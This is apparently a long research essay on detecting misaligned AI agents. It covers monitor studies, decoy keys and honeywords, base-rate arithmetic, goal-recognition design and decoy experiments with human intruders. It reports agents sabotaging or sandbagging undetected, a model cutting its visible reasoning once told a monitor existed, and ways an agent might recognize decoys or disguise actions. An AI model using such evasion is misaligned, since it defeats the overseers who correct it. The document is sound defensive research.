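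The strongest monitors mostly failed when the secret task took only one subtle action, or when the agent worked out an answer in its reasoning and wrote down only a few words. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that access to the agent's reasoning helped monitors when the reasoning revealed the secret task and the tool calls didn't. Other monitors detected the misbehavior but dismissed it. GPT-4o detected an agent running a program that looks for weaknesses in Linux, but concluded that this might be part of the assigned task. A declared scope might have prevented that mistake.

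By September 2026, a model's reasoning had become less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model received a real coding task and instructions to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems without being noticed. Monitors that saw its actions did significantly better than those that saw only its reasoning, the reverse of the December result. A monitor that saw the full record and was tuned to miss as little as possible caught nearly all the sabotage. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Astra was told to hide what it was doing and sabotage leaves more traces than a biased answer.

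In another of OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to attack a honeypot. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every attack until the researchers mentioned to Astra that such a monitor existed. Astra then wrote less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor with the full record still caught every attack.

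A clearer scope might have helped in one case where the monitor failed despite having the full record. Astra sent a request to an unmonitored system and described this as a narrow, permitted test, and the monitor accepted the description. A monitor with an independent list of permitted changes could have checked that description.

Making actions visible helps much less when an agent misbehaves by not trying. OpenAI also told Astra to perform badly on purpose on a coding benchmark and to avoid detection. The first stage of the company's production monitoring, which had the full record, caught 2.1% of these cases. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes missing information from information that is present but the monitor can't understand. Better tools and logs can make an edit easier to understand, but they can't record effort the agent never made.

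Recent evidence favors relying more on models' actions to monitor them. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But six months later, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra obeyed a constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra was easier than its predecessor to monitor from actions alone.

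Many operators have to rely on actions anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. But actions are not yet a full substitute for reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied small models that repeat some of their internal computation before producing each word. Even with these models, monitors that saw only actions scored much lower than those that saw the reasoning.

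### The cost of reading it all

More extensive logs take more work to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, far more than people could read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a review process that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the session, further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that extending monitoring to all of Astra's tool use outside the company came "with significant compute cost".

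Longer records can reduce detection. In METR's experiment, some transcripts, mostly those that included reasoning, were too long for the monitors to process. This affected 23% of runs for the weakest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and METR counted each one as if the monitor had flagged nothing. Splitting transcripts into pieces would avoid the limit, but a monitor that reads one piece at a time may miss a deviation that is recognizable only from an earlier step. Structured logs take less work to review because a program can pick out refused actions, unfamiliar keys and changes to tests before any model or person reads the rest.

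Operators can also choose a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and slightly lowers capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

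## Theory: how much an alarm proves

Misaligned behavior is probably rare, and this limits how much a single alarm proves. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agent sessions and the agent misbehaves in 10 of them. A decoy key with 60% coverage catches 6 of the 10. If the key also sets off a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 benign sessions, the 99,990 benign sessions produce about 100 false alarms, so only about 6 of 106 alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 instead, the operator gets about one false alarm, and about 6 of 7 alarms are real.

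### False alarms and rare events

These figures follow from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Let b be the base rate (the share of sessions that are misaligned), c the coverage and f the false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

```
b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)
```

Because b is so small, the false alarm rate matters much more than coverage. If a decoy caught all 10 misaligned sessions but also raised a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 benign sessions, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. The base rate is a guess. If 1 session in 100,000 were misaligned instead of 10, most alarms would be false even for the decoy with the lower false alarm rate.

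The formula supports triggering the alarm when an agent uses a decoy key rather than when it reads one. Suppose this halves coverage to 30% but cuts false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The operator gets three real alarms and one false one, and can investigate all four properly. But seven misaligned sessions go unnoticed instead of four.

Security researchers faced the same problem with human intruders. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 58% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson had no data on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators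 in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Tests of AI monitors can hide this problem because they contain so much misbehavior. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model monitor caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were real. *StepShield* calls that 8.1% rate realistic, but if only 10 in 100,000 sessions were misaligned, the same monitor would raise about 5,600 false alarms and fewer than 10 real ones. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), at least 97% of the runs that a detector flagged as failures had in fact failed, but so had 87% of all runs in the test. The paper acknowledges that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

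Raising the threshold for an alarm may not help much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors were for safe sessions, and that false and real alarms often had similar risk scores. Decoys are attractive mainly because they could have a much lower false alarm rate than a monitor that has to judge each action.

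Showing that a decoy has such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If an operator sees no false alarms in 10,000 benign sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. In the example, that would mean 30 false alarms alongside the 6 real ones. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 benign sessions without a false alarm.

### What more decoys add

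Operators can raise coverage by planting more decoys. Suppose a misaligned agent touches each of k decoys independently with probability p. It misses them all with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 20%, one decoy gives 20% coverage and ten give 89%.

Adding decoys also adds false alarms. If each decoy raises a false alarm in 1 of 100,000 benign sessions, a single decoy in the example produces about two real alarms and one false one. Ten decoys produce about nine real alarms and ten false ones. Using ten is probably still better, because the operator catches about seven more misaligned sessions with about nine more false alarms, but each alarm is weaker evidence of misalignment than it would be with one decoy.

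Suppose there is a probability r that the agent recognizes the whole class of decoys, perhaps because all the fake keys come from the same service, and avoids every one. Coverage becomes (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ). The table shows the effect when p is 20%.

| Number of decoys | Coverage if the agent never recognizes them | Coverage if it recognizes the class half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
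| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

If the agent has a 50% chance of recognizing one kind of decoy, adding more of that kind can't raise coverage above 50%. Adding a second kind helps more. If the operator plants five decoys of each kind, and recognizing one kind doesn't help the agent recognize the other, coverage is 56%, compared with 45% for ten decoys of one kind. The gain could be smaller, because an agent that has noticed one kind of trap may well become suspicious of others. These values of p and r are invented, though researchers have begun to measure both catch rates and recognition.

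### What silence proves

Bayes' rule also applies when no alarm goes off. The probability that a silent session was misaligned is:

```
b × (1 − c) / (b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))
```

Suppose an operator believes there is a 10% chance that a new agent is misaligned, and gives it a trial among decoys. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be misaligned. With 90% coverage, 10 of these set off no alarm. If false alarms are negligible, the other 900 agents are silent too, so a silent agent has a 10 in 910 chance of being misaligned, or about 1%. With 45% coverage, 55 misaligned agents are silent, so the chance is 55 in 955, or about 6%.

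The table lists these coverage figures for ten decoys. An operator who doesn't know that the agent recognizes the decoys half the time would therefore estimate the remaining risk at 1% when it is 6%. A longer trial might not fix this. If half of the misaligned agents, 50 in all, recognize the decoys every time, they will stay silent however long the trial lasts, and the risk can't fall below 50 in 950, or about 5%.

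The calculation also assumes that a misaligned agent would misbehave during the trial. If it misbehaves in only one session in 100, and the decoys catch 90% of those sessions, one session without an alarm lowers the 10% estimate only to 9.9%.

The absence of an alarm can look reassuring just because misbehavior is rare. In the example with 100,000 sessions, 99.99% are benign, so a session that raises no alarm is almost certainly benign even if the decoy catches nothing. Axelsson found the same for his network, where an event that raised no alarm had a close to 100% chance of being innocent at any detection rate. An operator should therefore judge a decoy by its coverage, which usually means staging misbehavior and counting how often the alarm goes off.

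### Honeywords

The formulas above take recognition as an input. Research on fake passwords offers a way to derive it. Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by guessing. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing several possible passwords for each account, only one of them real. The others are honeywords, and an attempt to log in with one raises an alarm. A separate, well-protected server stores only the position of the real password in each list, so the stolen file doesn't reveal which password is real.

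Juels and Rivest describe the theft as a game. The thief sees a list of k passwords for an account, one real and the rest fakes called honeywords, and either guesses which is real or declines to play. A correct guess gets the thief in unnoticed, and a wrong one sets off the alarm. The flatness of a set of honeywords is the highest success rate a thief who plays can achieve. If the fakes are perfect, no thief can do better than chance, so flatness is 1/k and the chance of detection is (k − 1)/k. With the recommended 20 passwords per account, a thief who guesses would set off the alarm 95% of the time.

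Imperfect fakes can still be useful against someone who tries many accounts. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of detection per account could be enough to reveal that a thief was exploiting a stolen file. If the attempts are independent, a thief who tries ten accounts has a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

In tests, attacks picked out the real password much more often than the 5% figure suggests. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used 104 million leaked passwords from ten datasets to test the four main methods Juels and Rivest had proposed for generating fakes. With 19 fakes per account, a simple attack found the real password on the first guess 29% to 33% of the time, on average across the datasets. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to 34% to 49%, and personal details such as names and birthdays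 raised it to 57% to 68%. The chance of detecting the best-informed attacker was therefore 32% to 43%, instead of 95%.

The methods failed because they mostly replaced characters at random, while people choose some passwords far more often than others. In one dataset, 1.4% of users had chosen "123456", but the generators almost never produced it as a fake, so whenever it appeared in a list it was probably real. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to 11% by combining three models of real passwords, though they warned that a better attack might succeed more often.

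*An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that, against the best possible attacker, flatness is roughly a/k + b, where b is the share of real passwords that the generator could never have produced. Adding fakes shrinks a/k but leaves b unchanged, just as adding decoys can't make up for an agent that recognizes the whole class. Even when b is zero, many more fakes are needed if they match real passwords poorly. If the fakes are uniformly random and people's choices follow a typical skewed pattern, holding the thief to a 20% success rate takes 175 passwords per account, compared with five if the fakes are perfect.

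More convincing fakes can cause more false alarms. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, considered thieves who know the same person's passwords for other sites. With 19 fakes per account, even the best method let such a thief find the real password 54% of the time, and 99 fakes reduced this only to 47%. The best methods made fakes that resembled the real password, which made the fakes easier to guess. With the method behind the 54% figure, someone who knew the real password but had not stolen the file could set off a false alarm 89% of the time, given 1,000 tries. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports that no major login platform had adopted honeywords after more than a decade, partly because of such problems.

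Access keys should be easier to fake convincingly than passwords because real keys are random strings. Huang and colleagues found that when people use a password manager, fake passwords are convincing only if they come from the same generator. A cloud provider can do the equivalent for keys by issuing decoys exactly as it issues real ones. The agent may still recognize a decoy from its surroundings, such as the name of the file it is in or an account that nobody seems to use.

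Honeywords also depend on the legitimate user knowing the real password. An agent that receives its key from the harness likewise knows which key is real and has no reason to try another. An honest agent that has to search configuration files for the right key doesn't know which is real, just as a password thief doesn't, and could easily pick a fake. Honeyword-style decoys therefore suit environments where the harness issues a key for each task.

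### Agents that adapt and alarms that cluster

Flatness measures the success of a thief who guesses on every account, but real thieves can choose the easy ones. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who started with the accounts where the real password stood out most. The attacker got into more than 600,000 of 8.1 million accounts before setting off 10,000 alarms. With perfect fakes, the attacker would be expected to get into only about 526. An agent could be similarly selective, using a key only when it was confident that the key was real.

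The formulas also treat coverage as fixed, although agents may change as developers retrain them or as descriptions of decoys spread. Suppose coverage in the opening example falls from 60% to 10% while the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000. The operator then sees about two alarms instead of seven, and only one of the two is real. The drop in alarms could look like an improvement, but nine misaligned sessions now go unnoticed instead of four.

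Another assumption that often fails is that alarms are independent of each other. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector set to flag 5% of harmless tool calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of sessions would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because flags clustered in the same sessions. An operator who looked only at the per-call alarm rate would therefore misjudge how many sessions a blocking tripwire would stop.

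Clustering also makes repeated alarms weaker evidence than they seem. If two decoys each give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 benign sessions, and do so independently, both will go off in only one benign session in a million. But an honest agent that searches the whole project for a word may read every decoy in it, and then the second alarm adds almost no evidence to the first.

Misaligned agents may also differ in ways that an average hides. Suppose half of them look for credentials and touch each fake key with probability 40%, while the other half only weaken tests and never touch a key. The average is still 20% per key, but ten keys give about 50% coverage, instead of the 89% they would give if every agent had a 20% chance of touching each one. More fake keys would catch almost no additional agents, but a tripwire on changes to the tests could catch the other half.

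## Theory: arranging an environment so that goals show early

An agent that eventually weakens a test may act like an honest agent for most of its session. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, study how to shorten this ambiguous period by changing the environment. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) looked for small changes that would make an agent reveal as early as possible which of several known goals it is pursuing. In their example, airport security staff want to know early whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates.

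### Counting the shared steps

Worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps an agent can take toward one goal while its actions still fit a plan for another. Lower is better, and at 0 the first step reveals the goal. Keren and colleagues initially counted only the shortest plans.

Their airport is a small grid. A passenger enters at S and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, to gate A or gate B:

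```
A . . . B
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Each gate is six steps away, four up and two sideways. A passenger who turns left immediately must be going to A. But one who walks straight up stays on a shortest route to both gates for four steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

Suppose the staff put a barrier between S and the square above it. Every shortest route then starts with a step left or right, and the measure falls to 0. The barrier removes 10 of the 15 shortest routes to each gate, but the other 5 still take six steps, so nobody has to walk farther. Keren and colleagues accept a change only if the shortest route to every goal stays as short as it was. If several changes lower the measure equally, they choose the one that removes the fewest moves.

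Changing the environment can also hide goals. In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) remove four moves from the same grid so that every passenger must take four steps before revealing which gate they are heading for. A harness that gives an agent only a general shell may have a similar effect by accident, because very different tasks begin with the same kind of command.

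### Searching for the right barrier

To compute the measure, a planning program finds the shortest routes for two imaginary passengers, one bound for each gate, counting each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. This reduction keeps them together as long as possible but is too small (less than a sixth of a step here) to make either of them take a longer route. The number of steps before they separate is the worst-case distinctiveness. If there are more than two goals, the program does this for every pair and keeps the highest number.

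Finding the best change takes much more work. The simplest search tries removing each move, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on, recomputing the measure and the route lengths every time. Even this small grid has 80 possible moves, which make 3,160 pairs and about 1.6 million sets of four.

Most of those combinations can't help. The measure doesn't change as long as the two routes that share the most steps remain available, so the search only needs to consider removing moves on those routes. With this shortcut, Keren and colleagues completed the search within 30 minutes for 95% of their grid problems, compared with 9% without it. However, they found an improvement in only 21% of the grid problems, and in 9% to 47% of the problems in three other domains. In most of the grids, no permitted change lowered the measure. Operators of AI agents may likewise have to accept some inconvenience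 to honest work for earlier detection.

### Detours and missing sensors

The single barrier works only if passengers take the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) considers passengers who will walk up to two extra steps. Such a passenger can go left, up and right to get around the barrier, then walk up the middle, and after six steps is still midway between the gates. The measure is 6 with or without the barrier, and Keren and colleagues needed three barriers to bring it back to 0. One barrier still helps a little, because hiding the goal now takes two extra steps, when before it took none.

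Gaps in observation cause a similar problem. Without sensors near the entrance, the staff can't see a passenger's first step, so the measure is 1 even for passengers who take the shortest route past the barrier. One well-placed sensor brings it back to 0. For an AI agent, a log entry plays the role of the sensor.

A fixed allowance of extra steps is still a poor description of people, who depart from the best route in systematic ways. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) learned these habits from data. They paid 200 people to play 15 navigation games each on 6-by-6 grids, then trained a neural network on about 70,000 of the moves. The network predicted 84% of moves correctly for players it had not seen, compared with 71% for a model that assumes people take a shortest path.

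The team trained another network to estimate worst-case distinctiveness directly from a grid's layout, given a model of how agents behave. This made the search much faster, because the program no longer had to solve planning problems for every candidate change. On 13-by-13 grids, the older searches took more than an hour per grid.

In a further experiment, Kasumba and colleagues had 200 people navigate 30 grids. Each person saw either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets, and the team counted the moves shared by people heading for different goals. The grids designed with the learned model of human behavior generally produced the least overlap, and an inference program predicted people's goals more accurately from partial routes.

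This is good evidence that the idea works outside simulations, but the conditions were favorable. The designers could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, which is far more than adding a single barrier. The players also had no reason to hide where they were going.

### Agents that hide their goals

Other researchers have studied how an agent can hide or reveal its goal through its choice of actions. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), an agent hides its goal by choosing actions that fit at least k possible goals, only one of which is real. An agent that wants an observer to understand it chooses actions that fit few possible goals. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) combines the two, so that the agent's friends can work out its goal but its adversaries can't.

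Hiding a goal usually stops being worthwhile at some point. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes an earlier finding that every route has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal looks more likely than any other. In the original grid, a passenger bound for A can walk up the middle and reach this point two steps from the gate. An operator needs the last deceptive point to come before the harmful action, which is difficult when that action is a single command, such as sending data to an outside address.

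These studies use planning programs built to hide their goals, so they don't show that language models will do the same. They often assume a naive observer, while Keren and colleagues assume that agents don't change their behavior because someone is watching. Both assumptions may be wrong when agents and observers can learn. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an agent repeatedly faces an observer that learns.

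### Legible and predictable behavior

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways in which a robot's motion can be easy to follow. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups. A straight reach is predictable, but a wide swing to the left is more legible because it rules out the other cup sooner. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. But *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating the motion beyond a certain limit confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

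A monitor that flags unusual activity checks whether an agent is predictable. An agent that reads the usual files, makes an edit and runs the tests is predictable even if the edit is a cheat. An honest agent that writes down the cause of a bug before changing anything may look unusual, but a reviewer can judge its work more easily. Operators who want legible agents could require such a note from all of them, so that writing one would no longer look unusual. A dishonest agent can write a false note, but a reviewer can compare it with the edit that follows.

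### How much one choice reveals

Observers can also add things that draw out differences between agents. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) discusses observers that act to gather information, including one that changes the environment to make an agent reveal its goal earlier. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies incentives that lead different types of agent to behave differently. A decoy key works similarly, because an agent with no use for other people's keys can ignore it.

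In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, in *Say Shibboleth*, proposed a measure of how well one such point in an environment separates agents. They call any point where an agent supplies input a gate. It could be a login, a web request or a form. A gate's discriminative power is the expected total variation distance between the inputs of two different agents:

```
power of gate g = average, over pairs of different agents, of TV(inputs of one, inputs of the other)
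```

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if two agents choose each input with the same probability and 1 if their choices never overlap. It is half the sum, over all possible inputs, of the absolute difference between the two agents' probabilities. Suppose the gate is the choice of which file to edit. An honest agent edits the program 95% of the time and the test 5% of the time, while a cheating agent edits the program 30% of the time and the test 70%. Both differences are 65 percentage points, so the distance is 0.65. If the two agents were equally common, an observer could correctly identify the agent from this one choice 82.5% of the time.

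The measure is less useful when misbehavior is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, 10 of them misaligned, an alarm on test edits would go off about seven times for cheating agents and about 5,000 times for honest ones. The decoy key with 30% coverage, which raised three real alarms and one false one, has a discriminative power of only about 0.30. An operator who chose the gate with the highest power would pick test edits, even though almost all of those alarms are false.

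Pasquini and colleagues instead wanted to identify the model and harness behind an attack. They couldn't compute the measure directly, so they ran simulated attacks and revised their honeypots to make the agents easier to tell apart. One honeypot offered access keys. An agent had to name its model to connect, then write short texts, such as a log entry, to get the keys. The identification program used the declared name if it seemed genuine. Otherwise it compared the agent's writing with samples from known models.

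This method identified which of 15 models an agent was running on in 90% to 92% of runs on two honeypots. Most of the success came from agents giving their own names, which alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs. Writing alone identified it in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. In a separate test, the researchers identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs, from details such as how long it waited for a slow reply.

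The declared names were easy to fake. When the researchers told agents built on six of the models to give a false name, the accuracy of identification by declared name fell to 8%. The program still identified the model from writing alone in 77% of those runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. This test was easier than the main one because the program had writing samples from the same models, harnesses and tasks.

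Whether agents gave the true name also depended on how it was requested. When giving a name was part of the honeypot's connection procedure, five models gave the true one in 14 of 15 runs. When a planted instruction requested the same information, agents recognized the instruction as prompt injection and never gave the information in 30 runs. Operators may therefore learn more about an agent by building the question into its work.

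The experiments identify which model an attacker runs on, but not its motives. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that behavior at a gate might also reveal intent. However, every agent in the study had orders to attack, so there were no honest agents for comparison. The writing classifier's accuracy fell by at most nine percentage points on kinds of task it had not seen, which suggests that an agent's style depends more on its model than on its aim. A gate that identifies models well may therefore reveal little about misalignment.

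### Where repair and cheating separate

These ideas can be applied to the refund test from the running example, as an illustration. The program returns 19.99 and the test expects 20.00. An agent can correct the rounding, add a special case for the purchase in the test, or change the test:

| Step | Honest repair | Special case | Changed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Run the test | Run the test | Run the test |
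| 2 | Read the test | Read the test | Read the test |
| 3 | Read the refund code | Read the refund code | Edit the test |
| 4 | Correct the rounding | Add the special case | Run the test |
| 5 | Run the test | Run the test | |

Changing the test has the same first two steps as honest repair, and adding a special case has the same first three. If the log includes the content of each edit, cheating can therefore look like honest repair for three steps. If the log includes only file names, adding a special case looks like honest repair for all five steps.

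Suppose the developer puts the refund rule in the task description and has the harness report whether the test passed but not the expected amount. An honest agent can now go straight from running the test to reading the refund code. An agent that wants to cheat still has to open the test, either to edit it or to find the exact purchase. The two paths now separate after one step instead of three, before the agent has changed anything, and the honest path is one step shorter.

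But honest agents often read more than they need to. An honest agent that opens the test out of habit again shares three steps with the agent that adds a special case, much like the passenger who walks around the barrier. The developer would therefore need to measure how often honest agents open the test, as Kasumba and colleagues measured how people move. Withholding the expected amount also makes some bugs harder to fix, and an agent that never reads the test can't notice that the test is wrong.

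The theory also requires a list of possible goals and assumes that each agent pursues only one of them. But an agent could fix the refund bug properly and also copy a key, much as METR's test agents completed one software task while secretly doing another. The agent would take every step of the honest repair, so an observer would have to look for extra steps.

Agents may also form the goal of cheating partway through. An agent that tries an honest repair, fails and then edits the test did not have that goal in its early steps, so no change to the environment could have revealed it there. In such cases, it makes more sense to start counting from the first failed repair, and to give the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck. An honest agent could then stop and ask for help at the point where another might start to cheat.

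## Experiments with human intruders

Researchers tested decoys on people more than a decade before anyone tried them on AI agents. Participants played impostors, who use somebody else's account, or insiders, who misuse access their employer gave them. A misbehaving agent is usually closer to an insider, because it has its own permissions and real work to do on the machine.

### What makes a good decoy

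Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009), in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, listed the properties that a decoy document should have:

- Believable: an attacker who sees one decoy and one real document can only guess which is real.
- Enticing: an attacker is as likely to choose it as a document they actually want.
- Conspicuous: an attacker comes across it after very few actions. A file on the desktop takes none.
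- Detectable: misusing it reliably raises an alarm.
- Variable: someone who has seen every earlier decoy still can't recognize the next one.
- Non-interfering: legitimate users reach their real documents as easily as before.
- Differentiable: the legitimate user can always tell that it is fake.

Some of these properties conflict. A file called "passwords" on the desktop is easy for a thief to find, but the computer's owner sees it every day and may open it too. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that the more enticing or believable a decoy is, the more likely its owner is to mistake it for a real document. Their answer was differentiability, which relies on the owner knowing something the thief doesn't. In a later study, for example, a student named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody called Sylvia.

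This answer doesn't work well for AI agents. An honest agent and a misbehaving one may be the same model with the same instructions, so an operator can't tell one about the decoys without telling the other. An honest agent has to work out from its task alone that it has no reason to open a file.

To test their decoys, Bowen and colleagues posted login details for several machines on web forums and chat channels, as if a novice had shared them carelessly. The fake users' folders held 50 to 100 files in total, including genuine personal data with the names changed, and the researchers added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords". In the first week, 20 people logged in. Almost all opened decoys among their first few files, but only five set off an alarm, because that required using the fake credentials.

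The trial shows that many more people can read a decoy than use it, even when all of them are unauthorized. But five in 20 is not a detection rate, because some visitors were probably just curious and the researchers couldn't tell how many. The trial also had no legitimate users who might have set off false alarms.

### How many decoys, and where

Ben Salem and Stolfo measured both sides of the conflict in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). Their software raised an alarm whenever anyone opened, copied or compressed a decoy document. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) gives the results in more detail.

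In the first study, 52 computer science students planted decoy files on their own computers, choosing the names and locations themselves, and then used the computers as usual for about a week. In the second, 40 people played impostors looking for valuable personal information on a lab computer with more than 100,000 files. The researchers put the decoys where the students had most often put theirs.

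| Decoys per computer | Accidental openings by 13 owners in a week | Alarms set off by 10 impostors | Average minutes before first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 |

Every impostor opened at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 17 of them did so in the first minute. If the true chance of catching an impostor within ten minutes were below 90%, the probability of catching all 40 would have been less than 1.5%.

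Ben Salem concluded that false alarms rise faster than the number of decoys. The evidence for this is weak, because one student caused nine of the 24 false alarms in the group with 40 decoys. Without that student, the rise is much closer to proportional.

Ten decoys look like a better choice than the 20 that Ben Salem recommends as the best compromise, unless catching impostors two minutes sooner matters a great deal. Impostors are rare, and ten decoys also caught all of them. With 20 decoys, there were six false alarms among 13 people in a week, which would mean about 460 a week in a company with 1,000 employees, compared with about 150 for ten decoys.

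The location of decoys mattered at least as much as their number. One decoy caught 28 impostors, and the students who had put a decoy in the same place never opened it by accident. Decoys in four other places caused several false alarms and caught nobody. The three decoys that impostors were most likely to open were all in folders on the desktop. One of these was a medical test result, which attracted more impostors than financial documents stored elsewhere, even though most of the impostors were looking for financial information. Ben Salem concluded that how easy a decoy is to find matters more than how tempting it is.

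The two impostors who took longest to catch had unusual plans. One was interested in the victim's online banking and ignored the documents folder, where most of the decoys were. The other guessed that anything important would be in the administrator's files. The first faced 40 decoys and the second faced 30, so having many decoys didn't make up for gaps in where they were placed.

Some false alarms occurred without any mistake by the owner. The music folder was the second-worst location for false alarms, probably because media players open every file there to look for new songs, including files the owner knows are fake. A coding agent that searches a whole project for a word could trigger false alarms in much the same way.

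Another comparison gives more encouraging evidence that honest agents would leave decoys alone. Ben Salem gave three groups of ten people access to a colleague's computer containing 30 decoys. Only one group had a malicious purpose, and its members opened nine decoys each on average, while the other two groups opened almost none. However, these innocent users presumably didn't read through the files as widely as an agent would.

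Decoys can also help confirm alerts from another monitor. Ben Salem built a monitor that learned how each user normally searched for files and flagged departures from that pattern. Using decoys to confirm its alerts reduced the false alarm rate from 1.12% to 0.77%. The gain is modest, and the remaining rate is still far too high for events as rare as intrusions.

All of these results come from impostors who didn't know about the decoys. Ben Salem excluded informed attackers, whom Bowen and colleagues had described as the most dangerous kind. Bowen and colleagues compared good decoys to good encryption, which stays secure even when the attacker knows the method, as long as the key is secret. They called the design of such decoys an open problem.

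### Bankers and fake loans

Opening a decoy is good evidence against an impostor, who shouldn't be reading anything on the machine, but much weaker evidence against an insider, whose job involves reading files. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai et al., 2016) therefore tested decoys that participants handled as part of their work.

The researchers first built a program that generates fake records, which people had difficulty telling from real ones. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes their second experiment, in which students played bankers who approved loan requests for a commission. The students could earn more by misusing the data and sending the customer to a private lender. The researchers mixed in fake requests that promised large commissions, and sending one of these to the private lender exposed the banker. When 20% of the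 requests were fake, the researchers detected all of the misuse.

Repeated misuse explains much of this success. If a banker diverts ten requests at random, the chance that at least one is fake is 89% when 20% of the list is fake, and 65% when 10% is. The large commissions would have raised these chances by making the fakes more attractive than ordinary requests. A banker who diverted a single request would have been much harder to catch.

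Shabtai and colleagues also told some participants in advance that the database contained monitored honeytokens. To the researchers' surprise, these participants behaved no differently from the others.

The role-play may explain this. According to *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), a blogger's summary of the study, the decoys caught all but four of the 173 participants, which would mean nearly everyone cheated. A student playing a banker has at most a little money to lose, far less than a real banker, who could lose a career, so the result is weak evidence that warnings don't deter real employees.

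The design is still useful because it avoids the conflict between making decoys conspicuous and keeping them from interfering with normal work. Every banker had to read the fake requests, and an honest one could process them normally without setting off an alarm. However, this made a fifth of the work pointless.

### Telling professionals about the traps

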